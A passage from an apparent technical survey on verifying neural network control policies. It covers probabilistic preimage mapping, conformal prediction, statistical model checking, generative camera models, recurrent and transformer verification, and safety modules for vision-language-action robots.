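They also introduced a randomised method, CountingProVe, which gives a 99 per cent confidence interval for the violation rate. For one ACAS Xu network, it took about four hours and gave an interval from 0.45 to 5.01 per cent. Plain sampling was faster and more precise for the same network and property. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) drew a million random inputs in 0.6 seconds and found a violation rate of 0.75 per cent. By Hoeffding's inequality,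 that estimate is within 0.16 percentage points of the true rate with 99 per cent confidence. The hardness result concerns exact counts, so it does not rule out quick estimates.

### Three ways to draw an approximate map

*PREMAP* (2024) uses linear bounds to map the states where, for example, a CartPole policy pushes left. It computes a linear function that never exceeds the score for "left" minus the score for "right", so the policy certainly pushes left wherever the function is positive. Those states form a flat-sided piece of the map. PREMAP then splits the input space and repeats the calculation to capture more of the states where the policy pushes left.

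This inner map contains only states in the set but leaves some out. PREMAP can also compute an outer map, which contains every state in the set and some outside it. The inner map is the cautious choice for listing safe states. The outer map is better for listing unsafe states, because leaving out an unsafe state is more dangerous than including a safe one.

ε-ProVe, the method in *Enumerating Safe Regions*, uses samples instead of bounds. It draws 3,500 inputs from a box and labels the box safe if all of them are safe, or unsafe if all of them are unsafe. If the results are mixed, it halves the box and tries again, down to a minimum size. With 99.9 per cent confidence, at most 0.5 per cent of each labelled box is wrong. ε-ProVe can therefore both include wrong states and leave out right ones.

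RF-ProVe, from *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025), permits the same two errors. It trains a collection of small decision trees on 20,000 sampled inputs, and each tree divides the input space into boxes. RF-ProVe keeps the boxes that seem to lie entirely inside the set, draws new samples to test any box that has too few, and discards any box in which a test fails. By the formula at the start of this section, a single box needs about 1,380 samples with no failures for the same 0.5 per cent error and 99.9 per cent confidence.

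The table gives results from the 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues. The number of pieces in each map comes from the RF-ProVe paper.

| Task | Method | Share of the set found | Share of the map that is wrong | Pieces | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0 | 131 | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0 | 15 | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 122 | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 15 | 0.3 s |
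| CartPole | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0 | 66 | 32 s |
| CartPole | ε-ProVe | 76.5% | 0.27% | 72 | 2 s |
| CartPole | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 22 | 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0 | 97 | 85 s |
| LunarLander | ε-ProVe | 76.5% | 0.5% | 440 | 12 s |
| LunarLander | RF-ProVe | 75.6% | 0.3% | 42 | 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0 | 1,002 | 656 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.0% | 0.3% | 4,929 | 260 s |
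| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 136 | 66 s |

VCAS (VerticalCAS) has three or four continuous variables, depending on the version. CartPole has four inputs, and LunarLander, a simulated landing craft, has eight. In Dubin's rejoin, an aircraft must join another in formation, and its policy picks one option from each of two lists of four.

Each mapped set contains the states in which the policy prefers a particular action, or pair of actions for Dubin's rejoin, although the survey describes these sets as unsafe. The difference does not affect the timings, but it does affect how to read the coverage figures, because a map that found 90 per cent of the states that really were unsafe would miss a tenth of them, and the system could still enter those.

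On VCAS, RF-ProVe was about 20,000 times as fast as exact enumeration, but it missed about a tenth of the set. The times for Dubin's rejoin are harder to compare because all three methods aimed for 90 per cent coverage and only RF-ProVe reached it. ε-ProVe was the fastest on CartPole and LunarLander, so RF-ProVe's more consistent advantage over ε-ProVe is that it produces a smaller map, which people can inspect more easily.

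### Coverage depends on the number of variables

The limit on wrong states does not weaken as variables are added, but the guaranteed coverage does. Suppose the true set consists of boxes at least k times as wide as the smallest box a method can handle. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe then both guarantee that the map covers at least

((k − 2)/k)ᵈ

of the set. For k = 10, this is 41 per cent with four variables, 17 per cent with eight and 7 per cent with 12.

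Even these guarantees have conditions that the experiments do not meet. RF-ProVe's theorem requires enough training samples in every smallest box. For four inputs at the tree depth used in the experiments, that means more than a billion samples, but RF-ProVe used 20,000. ε-ProVe's theorem requires the smallest box to fill a larger fraction of the input space than the permitted error. Since k must be at least 3, this is impossible for problems with five or more inputs when the permitted error is 0.5 per cent.

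The coverage figures in the table instead come from counting how many of 10,000 fresh samples fall inside each map. This is a reasonable estimate, and PREMAP's coverage is estimated similarly, even though every piece of its map comes with a proof.

The width of the ranges also matters. PREMAP mapped the correctly classified images around one handwritten digit, with 784 pixel values free to vary. When each value could change by 0.06, PREMAP needed two pieces and three seconds. At 0.09, it needed 563 pieces and six minutes to cover 75 per cent, although the volume of the input region had grown by a factor of about 10¹³⁸. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) describes a later version that can weight inputs by how likely they are, so a large region the system rarely visits need not dominate the result.

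### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a bound that a prediction's error is unlikely to exceed, whatever model made the prediction. Suppose a simple program predicts how far CartPole's pole will tilt during an episode. Engineers run 999 episodes, record the error in each and sort the errors by size. A new episode's error is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 positions in that list, so the chance that it exceeds the 990th smallest error is at most 1 per cent.

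The engineers can use that error as a safety margin. If they allow an episode only when the predicted tilt plus the margin stays below 12 degrees, at most 1 per cent of all episodes will be allowed and then fail. Other methods add such margins to reachable sets.

The argument requires the new episode to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the episodes is equally likely. Retraining the policy or stronger wind can break this assumption. The guarantee is also an average over all situations. A method could be wrong in a fifth of the hardest 5 per cent of episodes, never be wrong in the rest, and still meet the 1 per cent limit. For a limit of one in a million, engineers would need 999,999 recorded episodes.

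NNV's probabilistic method uses conformal prediction, which gives a probabilistic guarantee rather than a proof. The tool's 19 wrong "safe" answers on CIFAR-100 in 2025 may illustrate the difference. Under the rules that Kaulen and colleagues describe, a "safe" answer counts as wrong if another tool produces a valid counterexample. If the wrong answers came from the conformal method, its probabilistic claims may still have been correct. This is possible because, with 3,072 input variables, counterexamples can be so rare that random sampling almost never finds one, while a search that follows the network's gradient finds one quickly.

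### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking treats each complete run of the policy as one sample. Engineers simulate many runs, check each against a requirement such as "the pole stays up for 500 steps", and apply the formulas above. The runs must be independent, and the simulator must reproduce the real distribution of starting states and disturbances. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of about 26,500 runs for a 1 per cent margin and a 1 per cent chance of error, the values used in the 2026 sim-to-real work on CartPole.

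In 2025, Imrie and colleagues tested a delivery vehicle that was required to succeed at least 60 per cent of the time. It succeeded in 60.8 per cent of 500 tests, but the margin of error is about four percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, so the tests do not establish that it meets the requirement. More tests would narrow the margin.

Confirming a very low failure rate by sampling takes a lot of simulation. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers need about three billion simulated hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. A thousand simulators, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would take four months. Even then, the result would not account for rare conditions that the simulator leaves out.

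### Searching for rare failures

Engineers can find rare failures sooner if they steer the simulation towards them. Falsification does this by scoring each run on how close it came to breaking the requirement. For CartPole, the score could be 12 degrees minus the pole's largest tilt. An optimiser then changes the starting state or the disturbances to lower the score, and a negative score means it has found a failure.

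The search also gets harder as the number of values it must choose grows. If a gust can push the cart at each of 500 steps, the optimiser must choose 500 values. Keeping the wind constant for 50 steps at a time reduces this to ten, but the search then cannot find failures that occur only under a rapid series of gusts.

*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) compared falsification tools on industrial control systems with learned and conventional controllers. It found that the tools, most of them designed for conventional controllers, were not effective enough on the learned ones. Newer tools may do better. The counterexamples to NNV's answers in 2025 show that guided search can work very well on single decisions, where the tool can use the network's gradient. The 2026 survey still lists rare failures over long runs as an open problem.

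Falsification finds failures but does not estimate how common they are. A technique called splitting can do both. Suppose a failure has probability 10⁻¹², and engineers can define 12 stages on the way to it, each reached from the previous one with probability 1/10. They run 1,000 simulations for each stage, starting each new batch from the states where earlier runs reached the next stage. They then multiply the 12 estimated probabilities to estimate the failure probability. In the ideal case, these 12,000 simulations give an estimate with a standard error of about a third of the true value, whereas plain sampling would need about a trillion simulations to see one failure.

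Splitting works only if the stages lead towards the failure. If the policy fails in an isolated region with no warning signs around it, the simulations may head elsewhere, and the estimate will then be far too low.

### When is a statistical guarantee enough?

The best reason to use sampling is that engineers can apply it to the system they will deploy. They can test a real machine as well as a simulation, without needing equations for the camera or a verifier that supports the network's design. For example, ten test drives of Ivanov and colleagues' racing car revealed a failure that the proof had missed.

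Sampling also suits requirements stated as rates. If a warehouse robot is allowed to drop one parcel in a thousand, a proof that it never drops one is unnecessary, and 13,800 trials without a drop are enough evidence that it meets the requirement.

However, the guarantee depends on the test distribution, and differences between testing and operation can weaken it more when there are more variables. If any situation can be up to c times as likely in operation as in testing, a violation rate below e in testing only guarantees a rate below ce in operation. Suppose the variables are independent and each may take some values up to 1.5 times as often as in testing. With four variables, c can reach about 5, so a tested limit of 0.1 per cent becomes 0.5 per cent. With 12 variables, c can reach about 130 and the limit becomes 13 per cent. With 24, the limit can exceed 100 per cent, so it no longer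 guarantees anything.

A low violation rate under random sampling is weak evidence that a policy is safe from deliberate attacks, because an adversary can choose the one input in a trillion that fails.

Repeated testing can also weaken the guarantee. If engineers retrain a policy after each failed test and try again, they may eventually pass a bad policy by luck. If each test has 99 per cent confidence, the chance of this over 50 attempts can reach 39 per cent. Setting b = 10⁻⁶ keeps the chance below 0.01 per cent, provided that the engineers draw fresh samples every time, but it requires three times as many samples per test.

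## Can a policy with many inputs be verified in fewer dimensions?

A camera image of CartPole may give the policy thousands of pixel values, but only the cart's position and the pole's angle change from one image to the next. In principle, a verifier could work with those two variables instead of the pixels. Several methods reduce the number of dimensions in this or a similar way. Each relies on an assumption to leave out the other dimensions, and its proof holds only if that assumption is true.

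### Replacing the camera with a model

To follow a camera-based policy over many steps, a verifier needs to know which images the camera could produce in each state. No equation gives this for a complicated real scene. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a neural network to generate the images instead. The policy they studied steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera on its wing. The policy's input is only 8 by 16 pixels, but a grid with ten cells per pixel would still have 10¹²⁸ cells. They avoided this as follows:

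1. They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator and labelled each with two state variables, the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error.
2. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and a second tries to distinguish them from the simulator's. The generator takes the two state variables and two latent variables. The latent variables account for differences between images of the same state, such as whether a painted dash is in view.
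3. They trained a smaller ReLU network to copy the generator, because most verifiers need networks of this kind.
4. They fed the generator's output into the policy. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128.
5. They divided the two state variables into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each cell, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next.

The proof shows that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error. If that error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft also reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there.

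However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. The training images came from 200 metres of one runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. They also narrowed the range of each latent variable from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced flawed images near the edges. The latent variables have no physical units, so nobody can say exactly which real conditions this excluded.

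Katz and colleagues tested the generator by computing the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator could produce. This test can reveal features that the generator never reproduces, such as the painted dashes, but it cannot detect conditions that are missing from the training images.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reduced the error that builds up between steps. The original method rounds the reachable set outwards to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues instead analysed the generator, policy and dynamics together for two or three steps before rounding. On the taxiing task, this reduced the final reachable set from 661 cells to 240. Analysing several steps together requires more inputs, because the image at each step has its own latent variables. Two steps of taxiing need six inputs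 instead of four.

They also tested a car that must brake before it hits a stationary one. The state consists of distance and speed, and the generator has four latent variables. Simulations found failures in 3,463 of 10,000 cells. Of the rest, analysing one step at a time proved none safe, two steps proved 384 and three steps proved 2,669, which left 38.7 per cent of all cells undecided. As with the wrapping effect, acting more often made the policy harder to verify. When it acted five times a second instead of 20, only 3.5 per cent of cells remained undecided, although slightly more failed in simulation.

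Researchers disagree about whether the generator should have latent variables. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* removes them, so each state produces exactly one image. Across four tasks, this made the bounds on the safety margin 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. The method also splits a box along the state variable that most affects the policy's actions, instead of halving it along every variable. On CartPole, this reduced the share of starting states left undecided from 21.9 to 8.2 per cent. But because each state has only one image, the proof cannot cover changes in lighting.

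*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the latent variables but makes each one a physical quantity with a stated range. A proof can then cover a range of lighting, for example. To train such a model, engineers need the value of each quantity in every image. A simulator records these values automatically, but with a real camera someone would have to measure them.

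Akinwande and colleagues settled every cell of the braking task, 38 per cent of which Cai and colleagues had left undecided. They used the existing GAN, so the improvement came from their verification procedure, which combines simulation, splitting, multi-step analysis and working backwards from collisions. They also settled over 80 per cent of the state space in a colour version of the task, using their own camera model. Nobody had reported verification results for that version before. Settled cells can include those where they found a failure, so this does not mean that 80 per cent of the state space is safe.

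If engineers can describe the scene geometrically, they may not need a learned generator. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) treats an image as a set of separate objects, bounds how each pixel changes as the objects move, and combines the results. Its tests include CartPole. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) bounds every image that a moving camera could record in a three-dimensional scene made of Gaussian splats (soft coloured blobs). These bounds apply only to the modelled scene and do not cover changes to the real one, such as a person walking into it.

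### Replacing the policy with smaller ones

Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, leave the camera out of the verification and replace the policy instead. They approximate one large image-based policy with several small networks that receive the state variables directly:

1. They run the image-based policy from many starting states and record the state and action at every step. This requires a way to measure the true state, such as extra sensors in a test facility.
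2. They train small networks to choose the same actions from the state alone, a technique called distillation. The training also limits how steeply each network's output can change, which makes the network easier to verify.
3. They compute reachable sets for the small networks with Polar, one of the tools that Tian and colleagues used for comparison.
4. They run both kinds of policy from random starting states, measure how much they differ, and use conformal prediction to bound the difference.
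5. They widen the reachable sets by this bound and check whether every state in the final set meets the goal.
6. Where this check fails but simulations succeed, they retrain the small networks or divide the region and train a separate network for each part.

Geng and colleagues measured the difference in step 4 in two ways. The trajectory method bounds the distance between the states that the two policies reach and widens the finished reachable sets by that amount. The action method bounds the difference between the policies' actions and widens the range of actions at every time step, so the error can build up as the verifier computes the reachable sets.

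The table gives the share of safe cells that each method verified, using several small networks. The last column gives the share of the trajectory method's "safe" verdicts that were correct. The team counted a cell as safe if all ten simulated runs from it met the goal, so these shares are estimates.

| Task | State variables | Trajectory method | Action method | Conformal prediction alone | Correct "safe" verdicts |
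|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 79.4% | 40.5% | 65.6% | 99.9% |
| Mountain car | 2 | 72.1% | 26.6% | 46.9% | 97.9% |
| CartPole | 4 | 74.5% | 72.4% | 67.0% | 100% |

Verification took about six hours per task with either method. Using several small networks helped most on the pendulum, where a single network verified only 46.6 per cent of the safe cells with the trajectory method and 6 per cent with the action method. When the team added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the state before generating each image, the share of safe pendulum cells that the trajectory method verified fell to 52.7 per cent, but its "safe" verdicts remained reliable.

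Every method met the 95 per cent target for correct "safe" verdicts, but the formal guarantee is harder to interpret. Conformal prediction bounds the difference for one new run from a random starting state, with 95 per cent probability. Geng and colleagues make a stronger claim in their theorems, that the widened sets contain every run from the region with the same probability. The conformal bound could still be valid if the two policies behaved very differently on runs from 3 per cent of the starting states, but the widened sets could miss those runs. It is therefore safer to treat the result as a claim about a random starting state than about every starting state.

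The method removes the pixels from the calculation but not the state variables. For CartPole, the team divided each of the four variables into five ranges, which gave 625 regions, and sampled 60 runs in each. Twelve variables divided and sampled the same way would give 244 million regions and need about 15 billion runs.

### Splitting a system into parts

Six quadrotors with 12 state variables each have 72 variables in total. As with the cars on a shared road, a verifier can check each one separately if it assumes limits on the others' influence. This works only if the influence is weak enough, as a system with two variables shows:

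next x₁ = 0.8x₁ + cx₂

next x₂ = 0.8x₂ − cx₁

Suppose both variables start between −1 and 1. The proof for x₁ lets x₂ take any value in that range, so the next x₁ can be at most 0.8 + c. If c = 0.1, this bound is 0.9, and the same holds for x₂. Both variables therefore stay between −1 and 1 forever, and each proof has only one dimension.

If c = 0.5, the limit is 1.3 and the proof fails. No other pair of ranges works either. The system is still stable, because x₁² + x₂² falls by 11 per cent at every step, but a verifier can prove stability only if it considers both variables together.

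Many weak influences can also add up. In this example, the separate proofs allow a total outside influence of up to 0.2 on each variable. Four neighbours with an influence of 0.05 each would reach that limit, and a fifth would make the proofs fail.

Analysing the whole system can be practical even when it has many variables. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) includes a test with six quadrotors tied to the group's centre by a spring-like force. The method followed all 72 state variables and 18 controls together for 100 steps, or two seconds. On average, the computed position ranges were 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 sampled runs. The true overestimate may be smaller, because samples rarely reach the extremes in 72 dimensions.

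The running time was close to that for a single quadrotor because a graphics processor handled the larger matrices in parallel. Memory use grows with the square of the number of variables, so six times as many variables need about 36 times as much memory. The test covered only small uncertainties (0.05 in position and velocity), and the ranges may not stay this tight on other systems.

Another way to split a proof is to separate the policy from its environment. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) separates them to check whether a proposed set of states is an inductive invariant. For a box of states inside the set, a neural network verifier bounds the policy's actions. An SMT solver then checks that every action within those bounds keeps the system inside the set. If this check fails, the method cuts the box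 into smaller ones and repeats both steps.

The tested policies move an object through a two-dimensional maze. The largest had two layers of 1,024 neurons. The split method verified it in 1.9 seconds, or in 5.2 seconds when the size of each move was uncertain. An SMT solver given the policy and environment as one problem timed out after an hour on every network with more than 56 neurons per layer. For one network with 128 neurons per layer, the split method proved that the proposed set was not invariant.

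These proofs cover unlimited time, but someone has to propose the set first. The method also addresses network size rather than dimension, as the maze has only two state variables. Each cut halves a box along every axis, which produces four smaller boxes in the maze but would produce 4,096 with 12 variables.

### Merging states that behave alike

A verifier can treat two states as one if the system behaves the same way from both. Symmetry is the clearest case. Describing two aircraft at the same height takes eight variables: two coordinates, a heading and a speed for each. Whether they collide depends only on their relative positions, so the distance between them, two angles and two speeds are enough. ACAS Xu uses these five variables. If the aircraft also had to avoid restricted airspace, their absolute positions would matter and these five variables would not be enough.

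CartPole has a mirror symmetry. If we reverse the signs of all four state variables and swap the left and right actions, the physics stays the same. This halves the number of states to check but does not remove a variable. Similarly, six identical quadrotors can swap places in 720 ways, but a proof that uses this symmetry still has to cover a 72-dimensional state space.

The policy must have the same symmetry as the physics, and ordinary training does not guarantee this. Engineers can build it in. If f(s) is the score for "left" minus the score for "right" in state s, they can use

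g(s) = (f(s) − f(−s)) / 2

instead. Reversing the state then always reverses the decision. The cost is a second copy of the network in every query.

States that behave only approximately alike require an error bound. Suppose a function φ compresses the full state x into a few numbers, and a simplified model h predicts how those numbers change. The prediction must satisfy

‖φ(next x) − h(φ(x))‖ ≤ ε

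for every state in the region. A verifier can then follow the simplified model and widen its set by ε at every step. If h can stretch distances by a factor of up to L per step, the total error after n steps is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

For L = 0.9, this never exceeds 10ε. For L = 1.1, it reaches about 1,160ε after 50 steps. The compressed state must also keep enough information to tell safe states from unsafe ones. For example, a model that drops the cart's position cannot be used to prove that the cart stays on its track.

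Proving the bound ε for every full state requires working in all the original dimensions, so researchers often estimate it from samples. *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (2026) learns coordinates in which the system behaves almost linearly and uses conformal prediction to bound the remaining error, which gives a probabilistic guarantee. Its largest test was a simulated swimming robot with 28 state variables. The method makes verification easier mainly by making the dynamics close to linear, and the learned model can have more variables than the original system, as it did for a simple unicycle, where it used ten coordinates.

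### Extracting a decision tree

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the pole's angle is above 2 degrees. Each path through the tree ends in a leaf, which covers a box of states and gives one action for all of them. To check a single decision, a verifier only has to find the leaves that overlap the input region. With 1,000 leaves and 12 variables, this takes at most 24,000 comparisons.

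In 2018, Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, an influential method for extracting such trees. VIPER trains a tree to copy a network's actions, runs the tree, and records the actions the network would have taken in the states the tree reached. It adds these examples to the training data and repeats the process, so the tree also learns to recover from its own mistakes. Training gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. Bastani and colleagues used VIPER to produce a tree that provably never loses a simplified version of the game Pong, and another that provably stabilises a cart-pole system.

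Trees can become very large if the correct action depends on a combination of variables. Suppose a policy should push right whenever the sum of the pole's scaled angle and angular velocity is positive. The boundary between left and right is then a diagonal line, which a tree can only approximate with a staircase of boxes. With steps a tenth of the range wide, this takes roughly ten boxes for two variables. A similar rule would take about 1,000 boxes for four variables and 10¹¹ for 12 variables. Giving each box a linear rule instead of a fixed action, as Tian and colleagues did, can reduce the number of boxes.

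A decision tree also does not simplify the environment, so actions still branch and errors still grow when a decision-tree verifier such as VESPA analyzes many steps.

A proof about the tree applies to the policy in use if engineers deploy the tree itself. It carries over to the original network only if the network and tree always agree or the proof allows for their differences. High average agreement is not enough, because if the two agree on 99.9 per cent of decisions and disagreements are independent, the chance of at least one disagreement in 500 steps is 39 per cent.

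A verifier could check that the network chooses the leaf's action throughout each leaf, and allow both actions wherever this fails. But these checks involve the original network and all its inputs. If that network uses a camera, the verifier needs a model of the camera again.

### Do real data lie near a low-dimensional surface?

Many researchers believe that real data with many variables lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, an idea called the manifold hypothesis. Images of CartPole are an example, because the cart's position and the pole's angle determine every pixel if the background and lighting stay fixed.

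This does not help a verifier that knows only the range of each variable. Suppose two inputs are always equal and lie between 0 and 1. The real inputs form a line, but the smallest box around them is the whole square. A policy that fails only when the first input is 0 and the second is 1 will never fail in practice, yet a check of the box will find a counterexample. To avoid this, the verifier needs a function g that describes the surface. It can then check whether

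∃ z ∈ Z such that f(g(z)) ∈ Y,

where z contains only the few variables that determine a point on the surface. The generators in the camera methods play the role of g.

Sensor noise, dirt on the lens and other small effects move real images slightly off the surface. To cover such images, the verifier has to let every pixel vary slightly from its generated value. The taxiing query would then have 132 free inputs instead of four, although 128 of them would have narrow ranges. Katz and colleagues left this to future work. A deliberate alteration, such as a false line painted on the runway, could move the image much further from the surface.

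The states a policy reaches may also lie near a low-dimensional surface, for instance if the policy quickly cancels certain movements. *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (2025) studies the set of states that policies reach. Its assumptions differ from those of control theory, which usually takes the dynamics as known. A safety proof also requires a guarantee that the system stays near the surface.

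Suppose y measures how far a state is from the surface, and the policy halves y at every step while disturbances add at most 0.01. If y starts at or below 0.02, it never exceeds 0.02, because 0.02/2 + 0.01 = 0.02. A 12-variable system with eight such distances would then have only four variables with wide ranges. The verifier would still have to prove that the policy halves each distance, and that proof would involve all 12 variables, although eight of them would stay within 0.02 of zero.

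## Can policies with memory, and language models that act, be verified?

Suppose CartPole's policy receives only the cart's position and the pole's angle. One reading does not show which way the pole is falling, so the policy has to remember earlier ones. A recurrent neural network does this with a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step:

hₜ = σ(Wₓxₜ + Wₕhₜ₋₁ + b).

Here xₜ is the new observation, hₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state, Wₓ and Wₕ are weights, b is a bias and σ is a nonlinear function such as tanh. The action depends on the hidden state, so a verifier has to treat the hidden values as extra inputs. With two observed values and 32 hidden values, even a single decision has 34 inputs.

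The range of each hidden number is often easy to find, since tanh outputs always lie between −1 and 1. But most combinations of values within those ranges may never occur. Suppose ten hidden numbers store the pole's last ten angles, each between −12 and 12 degrees, and the angle changes by at most 1 degree per step. Given one angle, the next can then fall in at most a twelfth of its range, so real histories fill at most 1/12⁹ of the box of all combinations, or about one part in five billion. A verifier that checks the whole box may report a failure that happens only if the pole jumps from one limit to the other in a single step.

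We could add the missing constraint by hand in this example, but the hidden numbers in a trained network rarely have such a clear meaning, and the set of possible hidden states has no simple description.

### Learning which hidden states are possible

Marzari and Marchesini train a second network to recognise possible hidden states. Their method, RNN-ProVe, works as follows:

1. While the policy trains, record each environment state together with the policy's hidden state. Exploration during training means that the records include histories with poor decisions.
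2. Train a classifier on these records to judge whether a given hidden state is possible in a given environment state.
3. Choose a state to verify, sample hidden states at random from the whole box, and keep those that the classifier accepts.
4. Run the policy on each one and count how often it chooses a forbidden action.

They tested two kinds of task. In the first, one agent crosses a grid, seeing only the neighbouring cells, and must not choose a move that leads to a collision. In the second, two agents must both push when they stand in front of a box. The table gives the average violation rates with a million samples, and their margins in percentage points at 99 per cent confidence. The bounding method is an older technique that Marzari and Marchesini adapted to use the same classifier.

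| Task | Hidden units | Bounding method | RNN-ProVe | Margin | Sampling without the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 grid | 4 | 1.43% in 216 s | 1.42% in 0.03 s | 1.0 | 23.9% |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 grid | 8 | 13.0% in 1,051 s | 13.4% in 0.02 s | 1.05 | 21.2% |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 grid | 12 | no result in 45 minutes | 0.79% in 0.02 s | 2.61 | 4.9% |
| Box pushing, 10 × 10 grid | 16 | – | 1.18% in 0.02 s | 1.76 | – |
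| Box pushing, 20 × 20 grid | 32 | – | 1.73% in 0.05 s | 2.12 | – |

The last column shows how much impossible hidden states can distort the result. On the smallest grid, they raised the apparent violation rate from about 1.4 to 24 per cent. Marzari and Marchesini could also work out exactly which hidden states were possible on that grid, and the bounding method then gave 1.44 per cent, close to the lower figure.

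The speed comparison makes RNN-ProVe look faster than it is, because a few hundredths of a second cannot include training the classifier. In the last three rows, the margin of error is larger than the estimate, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to more than twice the estimate. Because the method counts every accepted hidden state equally, a rate of 13 per cent does not mean that the agent crashes in 13 per cent of its runs.

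The guarantee adds the classifier's measured error rate to two sampling errors. For example, a classifier error of 1 per cent and two sampling errors of 2 per cent each give a total of 5 per cent. This takes about 10,400 samples for each sampling error at 99.9 per cent confidence. But a classifier's accuracy does not limit the final error so directly. Suppose only 0.1 per cent of the sampled hidden states are possible, and the classifier accepts all of the possible states and 1 per cent of the impossible ones. The classifier is 99 per cent accurate, but about 91 per cent of the hidden states it accepts are impossible.

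This probably mattered little on the two smaller grids, where the classifier was at least 99.97 per cent accurate and accepted more than a tenth of the samples. On the 16 × 16 grid, the classifier was 98.4 per cent accurate, so up to about an eighth of the accepted hidden states could have been impossible. The problem may get worse with more hidden units if possible hidden states fill a smaller share of the box.

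An older approach replaces the network with a machine that has finitely many memory states. Marzari and colleagues note that the number of these states grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. If the method rounds each hidden unit's value to one of three levels, four units give up to 81 memory states, 12 give up to 531,441 and 32 give up to about 2 × 10¹⁵. However, a program can explore all the states of a finite machine and prove safety for unlimited time. As with an extracted decision tree, the proof applies to the original network only if the machine and the network always choose the same action.

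### Why transformers are harder to bound

Language models and many recent robot policies use transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and computes its output from all of them. It has no hidden state of fixed size, and if its input is a history, the number of inputs grows at every step.

A transformer's attention layer scores each pair of tokens by multiplying numbers computed from one token by numbers computed from the other and adding up the products. It then uses softmax to turn the scores into weights for an average. Neither step is piecewise linear, so a transformer does not divide its input space into linear regions as a ReLU network does.

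A verifier can still enclose each product between flat surfaces. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, then

xy ≤ x − y + 1 and xy ≤ y − x + 1.

At x = 1 and y = −1, the product is −1. The second bound is exact there, but the first gives 3. At the opposite corner, their roles are reversed. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use both bounds by writing the smaller of two quantities p and q as

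p − ReLU(p − q).

This turns the problem into bounding a ReLU, for which α-CROWN's search for good slopes already works. They tested the method on sentence classifiers with one to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact language model with four. They checked whether a sentence's classification as positive or negative stays the same when the numbers representing one word change slightly. The largest change they could verify was up to 3.6 times that of the previous method on six-layer networks, but differed little on one-layer networks.

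Attention averages token values, weighted by the softmax of their scores. If each score can vary independently within a known range, this average is largest when tokens with values above some threshold have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest. For 1,000 tokens, that leaves 1,001 combinations to check instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) computes this maximum exactly and shows that no sound bound based only on separate score ranges can be tighter. Its tests use small networks that classify images of digits and clothing, and it reports that exact methods for a whole attention network do not scale.

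All of these results concern classifiers and small changes to one input, as did the transformer queries in VNN-COMP 2025. Marzari and colleagues wrote in 2026 that verifying transformer policies that act on a history of varying length was still an open problem.

### Robots that take images and instructions

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction, such as "go to the red area", and outputs a robot's next action. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) split such a policy in two because they consider it infeasible to verify end to end with current tools. A large controller processes the image and the instruction and outputs a short list of context numbers between −1 and 1. A small safety module, with two layers of 32 units, receives these numbers and the readings of a few safety sensors, and chooses the action.

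Only the safety module needs checking. A typical property is that the robot must not move towards an obstacle that its sensors show to be close. The property has to hold for every possible list of context numbers, so it does not matter how the controller works or what mistakes it makes. This requirement is cautious because it covers lists that the controller never produces, just as a box of hidden states includes states that the policy can never reach.

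| Simulated task | Sensor inputs | Context inputs | Share of input space certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving around a flat arena | 2 | 64 | 99.4% | 23 s |
| Indoor robot, custom controller | 11 | 12 | 78.9% | 25 minutes |
| Indoor robot, SmolVLA controller | 11 | 16 | 91.2% | 45 minutes |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 3 | 128 | 82.7% | 55 minutes |

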